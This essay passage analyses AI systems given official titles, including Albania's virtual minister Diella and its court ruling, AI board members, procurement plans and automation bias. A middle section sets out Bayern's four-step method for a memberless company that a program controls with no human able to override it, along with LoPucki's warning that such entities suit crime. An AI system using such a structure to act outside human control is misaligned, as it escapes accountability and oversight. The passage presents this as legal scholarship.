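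The judges reviewed the case from written documents on 26 May 2026 and ruled on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints the court's announcement. Article 131 of the constitution lists the kinds of case the court can hear. The judges decided that the complaint was not a challenge to a normative act, a dispute between branches of government, or a question about someone's right to hold a constitutional office.

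A normative act sets a general rule, such as a speed limit, while a fine for one driver is an individual act. The court held that the passages about Diella were individual because they were addressed only to the prime minister and concerned only his legal position. They could affect him legally, but they did not by themselves create any powers or public bodies.

This distinction is sensible, because without it the deputies could ask the court to review every appointment as if it were a law. But a decree can be addressed to one person and still create a new kind of post. The court's reply depended on what it thought the decrees had changed. Aleksi (2026), in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, reports for the public broadcaster RTSH that the court considered creating the platform to be within the prime minister's powers. If Rama could have set up Diella without the decrees, they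 gave him no new power.

The deputies did better on whether there could be a dispute between branches of government. Begaj and Rama did not claim to be in conflict, but the court said a dispute could still exist, depending on which powers are at stake and whether one institution's act affects another's. But only an institution that is a party to the conflict, or directly harmed by it, can bring such a case, and the deputies were neither. Any 28 of parliament's 140 members can ask the court to review a normative act, so the 39 deputies were enough for that, but they could not speak for parliament as a whole.

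In practice, no one is likely to bring a dispute over Diella's title. The deputies said that the president had intruded on the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament. These institutions have standing to complain, but they have no political reason to do so, because Rama leads the cabinet and his party has a majority in parliament. The opposition, which does have a reason, lacks standing.

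The court can also review whether an official, including a minister, was eligible for the office, holds a conflicting post, or gained the office properly. But the judges found no actual office-holder whose appointment they could examine, regardless of what the decrees called Diella.

As a result, the opposition could, oddly, have asked the court to examine the eligibility of a human minister who held a forbidden second job, but not that of a program, which is further from meeting the requirements than any human. The court's position is still coherent, because the eligibility rules exist to keep unsuitable people away from a minister's powers. On the court's reading, Diella has none of those powers, so the government can call it a minister without making it one.

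Two of the judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, disagreed. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), citing the Albanian news agency ATSH, reports that they wanted to strike down the passages as incompatible with the constitution. They must therefore have thought that the court could review the passages, which the majority denied.

### A program without legal capacity

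The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri, the court described Diella, the virtual minister, as an inanimate AI program that is not a natural person and cannot act independently in law. The court found that Diella has no rights of its own, so it cannot take part in civil or administrative affairs as a separate party. It called Diella an instrument for processing data in public procurement.

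Diella is not a ministry either. The court associated a ministry with an organisation, its own property and legal responsibility for its actions, and found that Diella had none of these. A company that loses a contract therefore cannot sue Diella or a "ministry of Diella" and would have to sue the public body that awarded the contract.

These findings support the publicity view of the title, because the title gave Diella no formal right to decide anything. They also weaken the idea that the title legally shields Rama. The prime minister was the only person the court found the passages could legally affect, and they make him responsible for Diella. But responsibility for running a system is broader and vaguer than responsibility for a particular contract, so a prime minister can accept responsibility for the system and still say he knew nothing about the contract.

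Aleksi reports that the court found that Diella performs no public functions. That finding also depends on the facts at the time. If a regulation later required officials to award contracts according to Diella's ranking, the finding would no longer hold, and the reasons for refusing to hear the case would be much weaker.

### What the ruling leaves open

The court warned, on the basis of the rule of law, that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers. A power that the law gives to an official stays with that official, whatever software they use. Of the court's statements, this warning is the most likely to matter in later cases.

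The court rejected the case because it did not fit any of the three categories, so the warning about AI did not affect the result. A later court might give the warning less weight for that reason. The warning also leaves unclear how much an official may rely on software before the power has in effect been transferred.

The table applies the court's reasoning to four things the government or its officials might do next.

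| Possible step | Who could probably challenge it |
|---|---|
| Diella's avatar gives another speech as a minister | Nobody, because the speech has no legal effect |
| A cabinet regulation makes Diella's ranking binding on officials | 28 or more deputies, because it is a general rule |
| An official rejects a bid and gives Diella's score as the only reason | The losing bidder, by appealing against the decision |
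| Officials approve every recommendation but write reasons of their own | A losing bidder, but only with evidence that the reasons are not genuine |

The ruling therefore makes the title almost impossible to review. In the case described in the last row, a constitutional court that reviews texts would find little to fault, because the text would be lawful. Evidence of how officials behave would have to come from auditors or bidders' appeals.

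Almost 13 months passed between the first decree and the court's ruling, and the government could use the title throughout. If the government had given the system real power by decree, officials might have signed a year's worth of contracts before the court decided whether they were allowed to.

### Who may be a director

The law is usually clearer for boards than for cabinets, because company statutes specify who can be a director. The table shows the general rules in four places.

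| Type of company | Human directors required | Can another company be a director? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | All | No |
| Hong Kong public company | All | No |
| Hong Kong private company | At least one | Yes, unless its group includes a listed company |
| UK company | At least one | Yes, alongside a human |
| Kazakh joint-stock company | All | No |

None of these rules lets software be a director. Hong Kong and the UK allow a company to be one because a company, unlike software, has legal personality. VITAL therefore could not have been a director even if Deep Knowledge Ventures had also had a human director. Hong Kong's Companies Ordinance had required a human director since March 2014, ten weeks before the announcement.

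The UK's position is less settled than it appears in the table. Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, with room for exceptions, but ten years later the government had not brought it into force. Since November 2025, new human directors have had to verify their identity with the companies register, which provides another way to detect an invented person or a program with a human name.

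Delaware allows a corporation's charter to move some or all of the board's powers to another "person or persons". In Delaware's statutes, that term covers organisations as well as individuals, but not software. A corporation could therefore put another company in charge of decisions its board would normally make, even though that company could not sit on the board.

Under British and Hong Kong law, a shadow director is a person without a board seat whose instructions the company's directors are used to following. People who give only professional advice do not count. Courts can hold a shadow director to some of a director's duties. An AI system that a board always obeys cannot be a shadow director, because it is not a person, but someone who uses the system's settings to steer the board could be one. The shadow director rule protects against manipulation of an AI board member better than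 a rule about the AI's title, though a claimant would need evidence of who changed the settings and why.

### Samruk-Kazyna's special law

SKAI is the hardest of the corporate cases because Samruk-Kazyna has special rules under a 2012 law on the National Welfare Fund, the fund's formal name in Kazakhstan. According to Unicase, the fund defends SKAI's seat by arguing that this law provides only that the shareholder elects the board, whereas the general company law requires directors to be natural persons.

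Lawyers usually apply a special law in place of a general one when the two conflict. The two rules here do not obviously conflict, because one covers who chooses the directors and the other covers who can be chosen. The government could obey both by electing seven human beings. If the special law's silence removed the general requirement, it might also remove other requirements that the special law does not repeat. Unicase's reading therefore seems stronger, although a Kazakh court might give the government more freedom over a fund it wholly owns.

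It is also unclear who would take the question to court. A private company's minority shareholders might object to a program on the board, but Samruk-Kazyna has only one shareholder, which elected SKAI. A lender or supplier is more likely to raise the point, but only to escape a contract. If the fund could then show that enough human directors had attended and voted in favour, the decision would stand without SKAI, and the court would not need to decide whether SKAI was a director.

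The government could also settle the matter by amending the 2012 law. An amendment that gave SKAI a vote would need to specify who is legally responsible for that vote, because redefining "director" does not give software assets or make it able to owe a duty. In its present argument, the fund avoids this problem by treating the question as one of who elects the board.

### Bayern's company without people

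A company has legal personality although it has no body or mind. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that software could therefore gain most of the practical benefits of personality by controlling a company. His paper *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) applies this idea to the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose owners are called "members". An LLC does not need a board, so the rule that directors must be human does not apply to it. A contract called the operating agreement contains most of its internal rules.

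Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. This person adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act as a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers the program, and whatever money it needs, to the company.
4. The person withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The company can still own property, make contracts and go to court, but nobody left in it can overrule the program or rewrite the agreement. The software is the company's property, not a legal person itself. Yet whenever the program decides to buy something, the company is bound to buy it.

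The last step is the most open to doubt. Under a model LLC act that a number of states have adopted, a company must dissolve after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern regards this as a default rule that the founder can change, because it is not on the act's list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot override. A founder who did not trust that reading could try setting up two LLCs that are each other's only member, so that neither is ever without a member.

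Suppose a founder gives such a company $100,000, and the program later cheats the company's customers out of $1 million. The customers can sue the company because it is a legal person, but they can recover only what it still owns, including the program. They might also sue the founder, but if they can't identify the founder or show that the founder was at fault, no person is answerable for the loss.

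If Bayern's argument holds, a private company in the UK or Hong Kong could appoint the software-run LLC as a director alongside one human, and a Delaware corporation could use its charter to give the LLC some of its board's powers. The rules on directors would keep software from holding a seat in its own name, but not from controlling an LLC that holds one. None of the sponsors of VITAL, Aiden Insight or SKAI described such an arrangement; they gave a title to a program that had no legal personality. Bayern's method requires no title or announcement, because the program controls a legal person.

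### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted that Bayern's method could work but thought it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, terrorism and other harmful activities, because the risk of prison doesn't deter a program as it does a person. A program would have no comparable advantage in an honest business. Owning a company would also give the program a legal identity, which it could use to trade and build up wealth while the people dealing with it assumed that a human was in charge.

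LoPucki thought governments would find it hard to stop companies controlled by software. Software can control many types of company in many countries, not only American LLCs. If one place changes its rules, a company can quickly move its legal home. Governments also compete for registration fees, so some will keep their rules loose. Officials often do not know who controls the companies on their registers.

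The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed at the start of 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury which people owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so its registry will not reveal whether an American LLC has no human controlling it.

LoPucki's warning is less convincing about crime in the near term, because someone has to build and fund the program. That person can already hide behind an ordinary shell company with a hired director, and prosecutors can charge the founder of either kind of company. The argument is strongest for a program that keeps operating after its founder has died, disappeared or lost control of it, because the law then has nobody left to deter.

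His argument also depends less on Bayern's reading of the statutes than it first appears. A court might well decide that a company without members ceased to exist after 90 days. But until somebody brings a case, the company's bank and customers will go on treating it as valid.

### Objections to the memberless company

The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). One problem is that legislatures wrote LLC statutes for businesses that people own. The period without members makes most sense as time for a dead owner's heirs to take over. A judge who looked at the rule's purpose, rather than at which provisions an agreement can change, would probably not let a founder use it to create a permanent company with no members.

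In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern replied that his critics overestimated how easy it is to persuade a court to undo a business structure that meets the terms of the statute. He also pointed out that the method needs to work in only one state, and that lawyers could reach much the same result by other techniques. His reply is fairly strong. If a judge insisted on a human member, the founder could satisfy the law by paying someone to be one, and the company would still follow the program because the operating agreement would give that person no power.

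There are also practical obstacles. The US tax authority requires a company that applies for a tax number to name a human being as its responsible party. Banks have to identify the people behind a business customer, and many suppliers want a signature from someone they can call. These requirements make it harder to set up a company with no people, but perhaps a company could meet them by naming people who play no part in running it.

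That second kind of company is closer to the boards and ministries where AI systems have received titles. Samruk-Kazyna has human directors and Albania has human officials, so both meet the legal requirement for people. Rules about who can be a director or minister do not determine whether those people use their powers.

### Proposals to change the law

Several American states have passed laws to rule out legal personality for AI. A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise it, and Idaho and North Dakota passed similar provisions earlier. Utah's law would stop a Utah agency from treating Diella as a legal person. These laws do much less to restrict Bayern's method, in which the company is the legal person and the software does not need that status.

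Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company, or in a similar role, and would void any such appointment. It would also bar them from owning property. The bill would change little for most corporate boards. It would affect LLCs more, because "similar role" might cover a program that an LLC's operating agreement requires it to obey. But American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so a founder could try to avoid the ban by forming the LLC outside Ohio.

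In 2021 Wyoming created a legal form for organisations that run on blockchain software, and allowed an algorithm to manage them only if people could update or replace the underlying code. The founder in Bayern's scenario deliberately gives up that ability. Wyoming's requirement does not guarantee that anyone will supervise the program.

In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality. It treated this as a radical option and did not propose that Parliament adopt it. Legal personality would give an injured person someone to sue when no human was clearly at fault, but this would help only if the AI system had money or insurance. Without either, legal personality would protect the people behind the system more than a title such as director or minister would,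 because they could point to a legally recognised defendant that could not pay.

The European Parliament faced this objection after it asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the idea the following year. Requiring insurance would answer part of the objection, because victims would be paid, but shareholders or voters would still have no one to dismiss.

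In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson argued that American corporations should be able to hire a firm to act as their board, in place of individual directors. They were not writing about AI, but their proposal offers a less drastic solution. Such a firm could use an AI system as heavily as it chose and would be liable for the result, with its own assets, insurance and reputation to lose. Delaware would have to drop its requirement that every director be human. It would also need to require that real people own and control the firm, so that the firm could not be one of Bayern's companies.

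## Who decides on Albania's public tenders

In November 2026, officials still decided who won Albania's state contracts, as they had before Diella became a minister. No public record links any award to Diella. The government has promised that Diella will have a part in almost every stage of a tender, but it had not yet started to build the software for this.

### From help desk to cabinet

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for certificates and other public services. AKSHI, the state's information agency, built it with Microsoft. It later appeared as a woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha.

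Prime Minister Edi Rama promised AI procurement before he gave Diella a title. In March 2025 he said Albania would have the first system in Europe to run 95% of the process without human contact by the end of 2026, according to A2 CNN's *From zero capacity, procurement with 360-degree artificial intelligence* (2025). Tirfax News reported that Microsoft was a partner in this project too, and that Rama expected the system to be "fully operational" by then.

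Six months later, on 11 September 2025, Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Its title was State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, responsible for overseeing public procurement, according to the European Union's security research institute (EUISS, 2025). Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Rama promised tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

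The Albanian government chose to automate procurement, and set a deadline, before any AI system held office in the country. This order of events fits poorly with the view that titles make delegation easier. Giving an AI system a title may have made the plan more popular or better known, but it cannot have been the reason for it.

In Diella's first speech, on 18 September, the avatar told parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", Fortune (2025) reported. This was more modest than Rama's promise, because a system that ran 95% of procurement without human contact would replace a good deal of clerical work. The two statements are consistent only if the remaining 5% includes the decisions, which is roughly what Rama has said since.

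In the autumn of 2025 Rama also promised 83 digital assistants for members of parliament. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, each would transcribe sessions, brief its deputy on missed proceedings, draw on knowledge of EU law and suggest responses during debates. The firm expected this to make Albania's parliament the most closely AI-monitored in the world. Rama's Socialist Party won 83 of parliament's 140 seats in 2025. If only its deputies received assistants, the governing party would have help in debates that the opposition lacked, and the opposition could fairly complain if the state paid for them.

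The government expected the assistants to be working by the end of 2026. The published accounts describe the promise but don't report any deputy using an assistant, so there is no good evidence that the assistants exist.

### A system still to build

Rama's statements about the procurement system have become less ambitious. At an event for the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, he said the country was at "an advanced stage" of moving the whole process to AI. He added that a "very high percentage" of the work no longer involved human intervention, according to the text the Albanian Council of Ministers published.

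On 17 November 2025 he announced that the government was ready to begin building the system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The project was apparently at the same point in mid-May 2026, when he said in a press conference that Albania was "now ready to move into the phase of building" it, according to the agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*. By then experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, and the World Bank had just cleared them.

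The World Bank's clearance is a "no objection", which lets a project the Bank helps finance move to its next step. It isn't evidence that the system works, because there was no system to test.

The government deserves some credit for the delay. Connecting a chatbot to the state's contracts in September 2025 would have been reckless, and the 450 pages of specifications suggest that somebody has thought about the details. But a system that builders were only about to start on in mid-November will not be fully operational by the end of December. In May, Rama talked instead about finishing it within the government's current term, with EU membership by 2030 as the larger goal.

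The new software may also have little in common with the Diella that became a minister. The researcher Alba Brojka concluded that AKSHI would buy a different system for procurement. Rama, however, uses the name Diella for both, much as Samruk-Kazyna does with SKAI. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, Brojka (2026) calls Rama's announcement political communication bordering on public relations.

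Progress on tenders is hard to judge because the public-services assistant and the new tender system are both called Diella. A headline from Mapo's *Diella futet në çdo hallkë të tenderëve* and related coverage credited "Diella 4.0" with 20,000 interactions a day just as the work on tenders was about to start. Those interactions were presumably with people using public services, so they are evidence that the assistant is popular, but not that it can handle contracts. If the new system works, the government will probably present it as a more capable version of the assistant, even if the two share little more than a name.

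Rama announced in November that a virtual assistant called Gjoni would join Diella in the procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

In late October, the columnist Thoma Gëllçi had welcomed "good news" from the prime minister's office in *Kryeministri po e kupton çfarë është Diella* ("The prime minister is coming to understand what Diella is"). Rama may have changed his mind, but he did not give up the project. In his speech of 17 November, he placed specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids under Diella's "supervision". The government's summary of the speech added that humans would still make the decisions.

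Those two statements are hard to reconcile, since a supervisor normally has authority over the people doing the work. Rama may only have meant that software would check each step. The Constitutional Court had warned in October that AI cannot replace public powers, which gave him a reason to stress the human role. But he had already promised in May that anyone with a complaint could have the whole process reviewed by hand.

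### One tender, stage by stage

One small contract, for example, covered 24 months of printed forms and other printing for the regional hospital in Berat. The buyer was the Central Purchasing Operator, a state body that runs tenders for other institutions. Open Procurement Albania, a public database of tenders, lists a price ceiling of 4,207,976 lek before tax, or about €46,000. The winning firm's price was 2,679,600 lek, about €30,000.

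The table shows what the government has promised AI would do in a tender like this one and what was in place by November 2026.

| Stage | Promised role for AI | In place by November 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Draft the technical requirements | Legal permission, but no known tool | Officials |
| Price ceiling | Calculate it | No known tool | Officials |
| Eligibility | Collect each firm's records from over 40 public registers | A legal definition of the "virtual dossier" | Officials |
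| Bids | Guide firms through a process entirely on screen | Online bidding, with no known AI | The bidders |
| Evaluation | Examine and assess the offers | No known tool | An evaluation commission |
| Award | Give the commission its information | No recorded role | The "competent commission" |
| Appeal | Freeze and unfreeze tenders, and keep a full record | Legal permission, but no known tool | The Public Procurement Commission |

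Albania already runs its tenders online. *Manual teknik* (2025), the guide to the system from the Public Procurement Agency (Agjencia e Prokurimit Publik), dates from three months before Diella's appointment. It first describes the administrator in each buying institution. The administrator's tasks include creating accounts for the other users, who run the tenders.

The new system would probably help soonest with checking eligibility, although this stage barely needs AI. Firms now have to gather papers from different offices before bidding. Rama plans for the system to fetch the same information from public registers and put it in a virtual dossier that the firm opens with one click. Officials could then no longer alter a firm's documents or claim to have lost them. If the tax register has a reliable entry for every company, an ordinary database query is enough to check whether the Berat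 bidders owe tax.

The virtual dossier is also older than Diella. Kuvendi i Shqipërisë's *ligj nr. 16 dt. 8.2.2024* (2024), an act of Albania's parliament, defined it in February 2024 as a set of documents that comes from other electronic systems or from the firm. Almost three years later, Rama was still presenting it as a future plan. The dossier would also move the opportunity for fraud to the systems that supply the documents, because a person who could edit the tax register could disqualify a firm without touching the tender.

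AI could be more useful in setting the price ceiling. The winner in Berat charged 36% less than the ceiling. Competition may have been strong, or the ceiling may have been too high, and a program trained on hundreds of printing contracts might have set one closer to the winning price. The government could test this cheaply on finished tenders, without a new law or a live contract. It could give the software the tender files without the results, have it estimate a fair price for each, and compare its estimates with the officials' ceilings and the winning bids. Accurate estimates would be the first real evidence that Diella can do part of the job.

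Drafting specifications is riskier because a dishonest official can write requirements that only one firm meets, such as an unusual paper size that only a friend's machine can print. Software could compare the draft with similar contracts and flag the odd requirement. But if the same official tells the software what a hospital needs, it may just improve the wording of the unfair requirement.

### What the procurement law allows

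The 2024 amendments to the procurement law, which predate Diella, let AI do four things, according to Brojka:

- help to draft requests for proposals;
- support electronic auctions and the dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that new firms can join;
- freeze or unfreeze a tender automatically as a complaint proceeds;
- monitor how a firm carries out its contract.

Diella's list of powers does not include a general power to evaluate bids, even though her best-known promised task is to assess every bid. The closest item is the electronic auction, in which the computer ranks bidders as they lower their prices. But that ranking is arithmetic, and it applies only to contracts that the state can award by auction.

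Brojka finds the amendments permissive and vague. They do not name the kinds of AI that officials may use, or the institution that would be liable if the system went wrong. She also thinks they should have defined the problem AI is meant to solve before listing where it could be used. Nothing in the law therefore supports the claim that AI will reduce corruption.

Rama said in November that the government had approved a new procurement bill a few days earlier, and that it would complete Albania's alignment with EU rules. Draft amendments on the government's consultation site, Konsultimi Publik, may be an earlier version of this bill. The first of them extend the law's principles to bidders, widen its definition of innovation and add the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. These changes would not let an AI system award a contract, and neither would the bill as Rama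 described it.

### An honest calculation with a chosen winner

Even a system that nobody could bribe would not make a tender "100% incorruptible". Suppose a ministry is hiring a maintenance firm. Firm A asks for €900,000 and has six years of experience, while Firm B asks for €1 million and has ten. The software gives the cheaper bid full marks for price and the more experienced firm full marks for experience, and scores the other firm in proportion on each. The table shows the results under two sets of weights for price and experience.

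| Weights | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 90, experience 10 | 96 | 91 | Firm A |
| Price 70, experience 30 | 88 | 93 | Firm B |

The software calculates both results correctly and applies the same rule to each firm. But a person who knows roughly what each firm will offer can choose the winner by choosing the weights, at a cost to the state of €100,000. There may also be a good reason to value experience highly. The calculation looks the same in either case, so an auditor would have to ask who set the weights, when, and why.

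If the system were trained on past tenders, it could learn from past favours, just as SKAI could from old board papers. Brojka recommends removing tenders flagged for corruption. This would help, but contracts rigged skilfully enough to escape notice would stay in the data as examples of good practice.

### What the tender records contain

The Open Procurement Albania database lists 1,165 tenders the Central Purchasing Operator has announced, with ceilings totalling 37.5 billion lek, or about €414 million. It lists 549 of them as having a winner. It has columns for the buyer, the institution that needs the goods, the ceiling, the winner and the price, but none for any role Diella played.

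Other sources don't mention a contract decided by Diella either. Rama gave many procurement figures in his long speeches of May and November 2026 and had good reason to mention such a contract, but all his examples of Diella's work on tenders were in the future. Brojka sent questions to AKSHI and had received no answer when she published her study in May. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu in February that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker, and Shehu called it a chatbot.

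The records support the conclusion that Diella has no official part in awards. But a database of winners and prices would not show how much individual officials use AI on their own, for example by privately asking Diella or another chatbot to compare two offers.

Much of the power over public tenders has moved from people in the ministries to people at the Central Purchasing Operator. Rama said in May that ministries no longer run tenders and that ministers "no longer have any connection whatsoever" with them. The government is encouraging local councils to use the operator as well. This change has affected hundreds of contracts, but no one can identify a contract that Diella's appointment has affected.

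Centralisation probably makes some kinds of favouritism harder, because a minister can't simply tell a subordinate which firm should win, but it also gives anyone who wants to rig contracts a single body to target. This ordinary reorganisation, rather than the appointment of an AI minister, has also changed who is answerable for Albania's tenders. Parliament can question the minister of health about a hospital contract, but the minister can now reply that another institution ran the tender.

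Rama gives the operator much of the credit for recent savings. In the 549 tenders with a winner, prices were 3.1 billion lek (about €34 million), or 15%, below the ceilings. Savings measured this way depend on ceilings that officials set, so an official who set every ceiling 10% too high would appear to save the state money. If Diella eventually calculates the ceilings, better estimates might shrink the apparent savings even as the state paid less.

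### The government's case

Rama's best defence is that procurement was improving anyway. He said in November that the state awarded 31% of its contracts by direct negotiation without prior notice in 2012, the year before he took office, and 2.4% last year. SIGMA, which assesses public administration for the EU, gave Albania's procurement 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region. Only 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with an EU average of 32.3%. Tenders attracted 3.7 bidders on average, compared with 3.2 in the EU.

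These figures are respectable, and foreign coverage of Diella seldom mentions them. But the 2.4% is a share of procedures, and a few large contracts without competition could account for a much larger share of the money. A high number of bidders is also limited evidence of honesty, because firms that rig bids often submit losing offers to make a tender seem competitive. Small and medium-sized firms win 93% of contracts in Albania, compared with 46% in the EU, but Rama himself conceded that the two economies have different structures.

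The improvement also happened without an AI system deciding anything. New rules, online bidding, training and a central buyer seem to have achieved a great deal. If so, the claim that Albania needs an incorruptible machine to clean up its tenders is weaker than Rama made it sound in September 2025. Plenty of corruption remains. Brojka cites a count of 30 former senior officials charged in corruption cases and 10 convicted.

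Rama's second argument is a reply to people who say that algorithms can be manipulated. He mentioned a public exchange about this with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He replied that every step Diella takes will leave a record, that anybody can have the process repeated by hand, and that "the competent commission" will take the final decision using the information Diella supplies. He also left responsibility with people in his UN speech in September 2026.

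This design is reasonable, but it is far from running 95% of the process without human contact, unless the commission's members do very little. If Diella gives them only a ranking and a summary, they will make the final decision without seeing most of the information it depends on. A complete record would let a losing bidder find a mistake later, if it included the reasons for each score.

The government may also have a legal motive for stressing that a human makes the decision. Albania has to adopt the EU's AI Act to become a member. As Brojka explains, the act places heavy duties on high-risk systems but exempts some that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare work for a human to review. A procurement system may not count as high-risk. If it did, having Diella only prepare files would make it easier for the government to comply.

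The third argument is that firms would spend less time on paperwork, officials would work faster, and smaller businesses might bid more often. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that AI would also analyse risk. Brazil's comptroller already uses a system called Alice to look for signs of fraud in tenders, and Portugal's court of auditors uses AI to check contracts afterwards. Brojka cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 54% of AI uses in procurement supported planning before a tender and 31% supported the tender itself.

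Rama says Albania's project is the first to join all the stages in one chain, and he may prove right. Systems without an official title are already doing work abroad that Albania's minister for artificial intelligence has not yet started.

In February 2026, before the new system was running, the World Governments Summit in Dubai chose Diella from more than 1,500 entries for an award for forward-looking government. The Lowy Institute found that the experiment felt remote from everyday life in Albania, particularly in rural areas with poor internet access. The publicity view explains this record better than its rivals, though it would explain it less well if the new system were running and its scores were affecting who won contracts.

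### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered precautionary measures, including house arrest, against senior AKSHI officials whom special anti-corruption prosecutors suspected of corruption and abuse of office. According to Shehu, the case reportedly concerns irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure and services. Precautionary measures restrict suspects during an investigation and are not a finding of guilt. The case was still under investigation when Shehu wrote about it in February 2026.

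The suspicion concerns how people at AKSHI bought technology, not anything Diella produced, and there is no known case of Diella scoring a bid. The court's measures give more reason to distrust the agency. But to prove Sula's claim that Diella is a smokescreen, prosecutors would have to show that officials created or promoted it to hide the diversion of public money.

The investigation matters more for the system the government wants to build. AKSHI manages the state's databases and the e-Albania site. Diella is supposed to draw on more than 40 public registers, so an agency in AKSHI's position could influence both the information used in a tender and the software that processes it. Mark Marku, a media scholar at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that allegations against such an institution inevitably damage the credibility of a system meant to stop corruption. That damage would be deserved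 if the same few people could change a register, adjust the software and edit the log.

Rama announced in May that a new state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, would work alongside AKSHI. It is supposed to pay specialists more than any private firm does, and the government will use it to recruit people for the procurement project. Having the company build the software while AKSHI keeps the registers could provide a useful check. But both answer to the same government, so an outside auditor would still need access to the system.

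### Anila Bisha's face and voice

In December 2024, Anila Bisha signed a contract that, according to her court filing, let the government use her image and voice for the assistant on e-Albania for one year. She was at home with her family in September 2025 when she learned from television that Rama had promoted the assistant to minister. They laughed about it at first, she told Shehu, but then strangers began to call her "Minister Diella".

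She is seeking €1 million in moral damages in a lawsuit against Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the private company that helped produce the avatar. The government says her claim has no basis and that the court will decide. She also asked the administrative court to suspend the use of her face and voice until it rules, and the court set a hearing on that request for 23 February 2026.

The legal question is mostly about personal data. Elton Peppo, a law professor in Tirana, told Shehu that a person's image and voice count as personal data under Albanian law, and that using them beyond the agreed time or purpose is a breach. On Bisha's account of the contract, the government could have exceeded the agreed purpose by making the assistant a minister, and the agreed time if it kept using her likeness after December 2025 without a new agreement. Although the government could argue that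 the minister is the same digital assistant in a new role, an actor might agree to play an assistant that explains how to renew a document but refuse to play a minister who speaks for the state.

The lawsuit cannot settle who decides on tenders, because the government could give Diella a new face and voice without changing what the software does. The case does show how little Diella's public persona has to do with the procurement system, since the face and voice people recognise belong to an actor who has no say over the persona or the system.

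Bisha told Shehu that she had sometimes worried about what her double would say, particularly in parliament. Other people write the scripts, and published accounts of Diella's speeches do not name them. This would matter less for a human minister, because ministers who read out a speechwriter's text are still responsible for it. Diella cannot refuse a line, so whoever approves the text is speaking for the state.

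Diella has continued to appear in public. At an event in Pogradec in August 2026, as the education minister, Mirela Kumbaro, came into view, Rama asked Diella what it thought of its colleagues. The avatar called Kumbaro a colleague with valuable experience in public service. Dervishi (2026) made up franker answers about the rest of the cabinet in a satirical column, *Çfarë mendon Diella për kolegët?*. In the column, Diella replies that it needs more memory when Rama asks about the minister responsible for fighting corruption.

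On 17 November, Diella gave a speech presenting the new purchasing model, which was meant to reduce bureaucracy and increase transparency, according to *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026). The system did not yet exist, and the speech was Diella's most visible contribution to public procurement in the fourteen months since its appointment.

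## Whether human members defer to an AI member

Edi Rama has promised that a commission of officials will make the final decision on each Albanian tender, using information from Diella. IHC and Samruk-Kazyna also have human majorities on their boards. How much these people actually decide depends on how often they would follow the AI system when it is wrong.

A moderately persuasive AI observer can influence a board's decision about as much as an extra vote would. Suppose the purchase is a bad one, and each of the invented company's six directors independently has a 40% chance of voting for it. It then passes 18% of the time. Adding an AI member that votes in favour without changing anyone's mind raises this to 46%. If the system is only an observer, but its advice raises each director's chance of voting in favour to 55%, the purchase passes 44% of the time.

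### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People can err by trusting a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is acting on a wrong recommendation or overlooking a problem that the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion is giving an algorithm's advice too little weight, even when it is better than one's own judgement. The term originally described people who stopped relying on a forecasting program after seeing it make a mistake, although it was still more accurate than they were.

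Automation bias is most likely when a system is usually right. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate the people overseeing it. A director who has checked fifty sound recommendations has little reason to check the next one carefully. In some conditions of an experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants also followed wrong advice more often when the AI was overconfident.

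Algorithm aversion is more common when a question seems to depend on feelings or morals. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had people in Japan each make 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants answered, read an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time on every task, while participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time. When a single AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 54% of the time on income, 43% on dating and 33% on reoffending. One participant in the reoffending task wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility".

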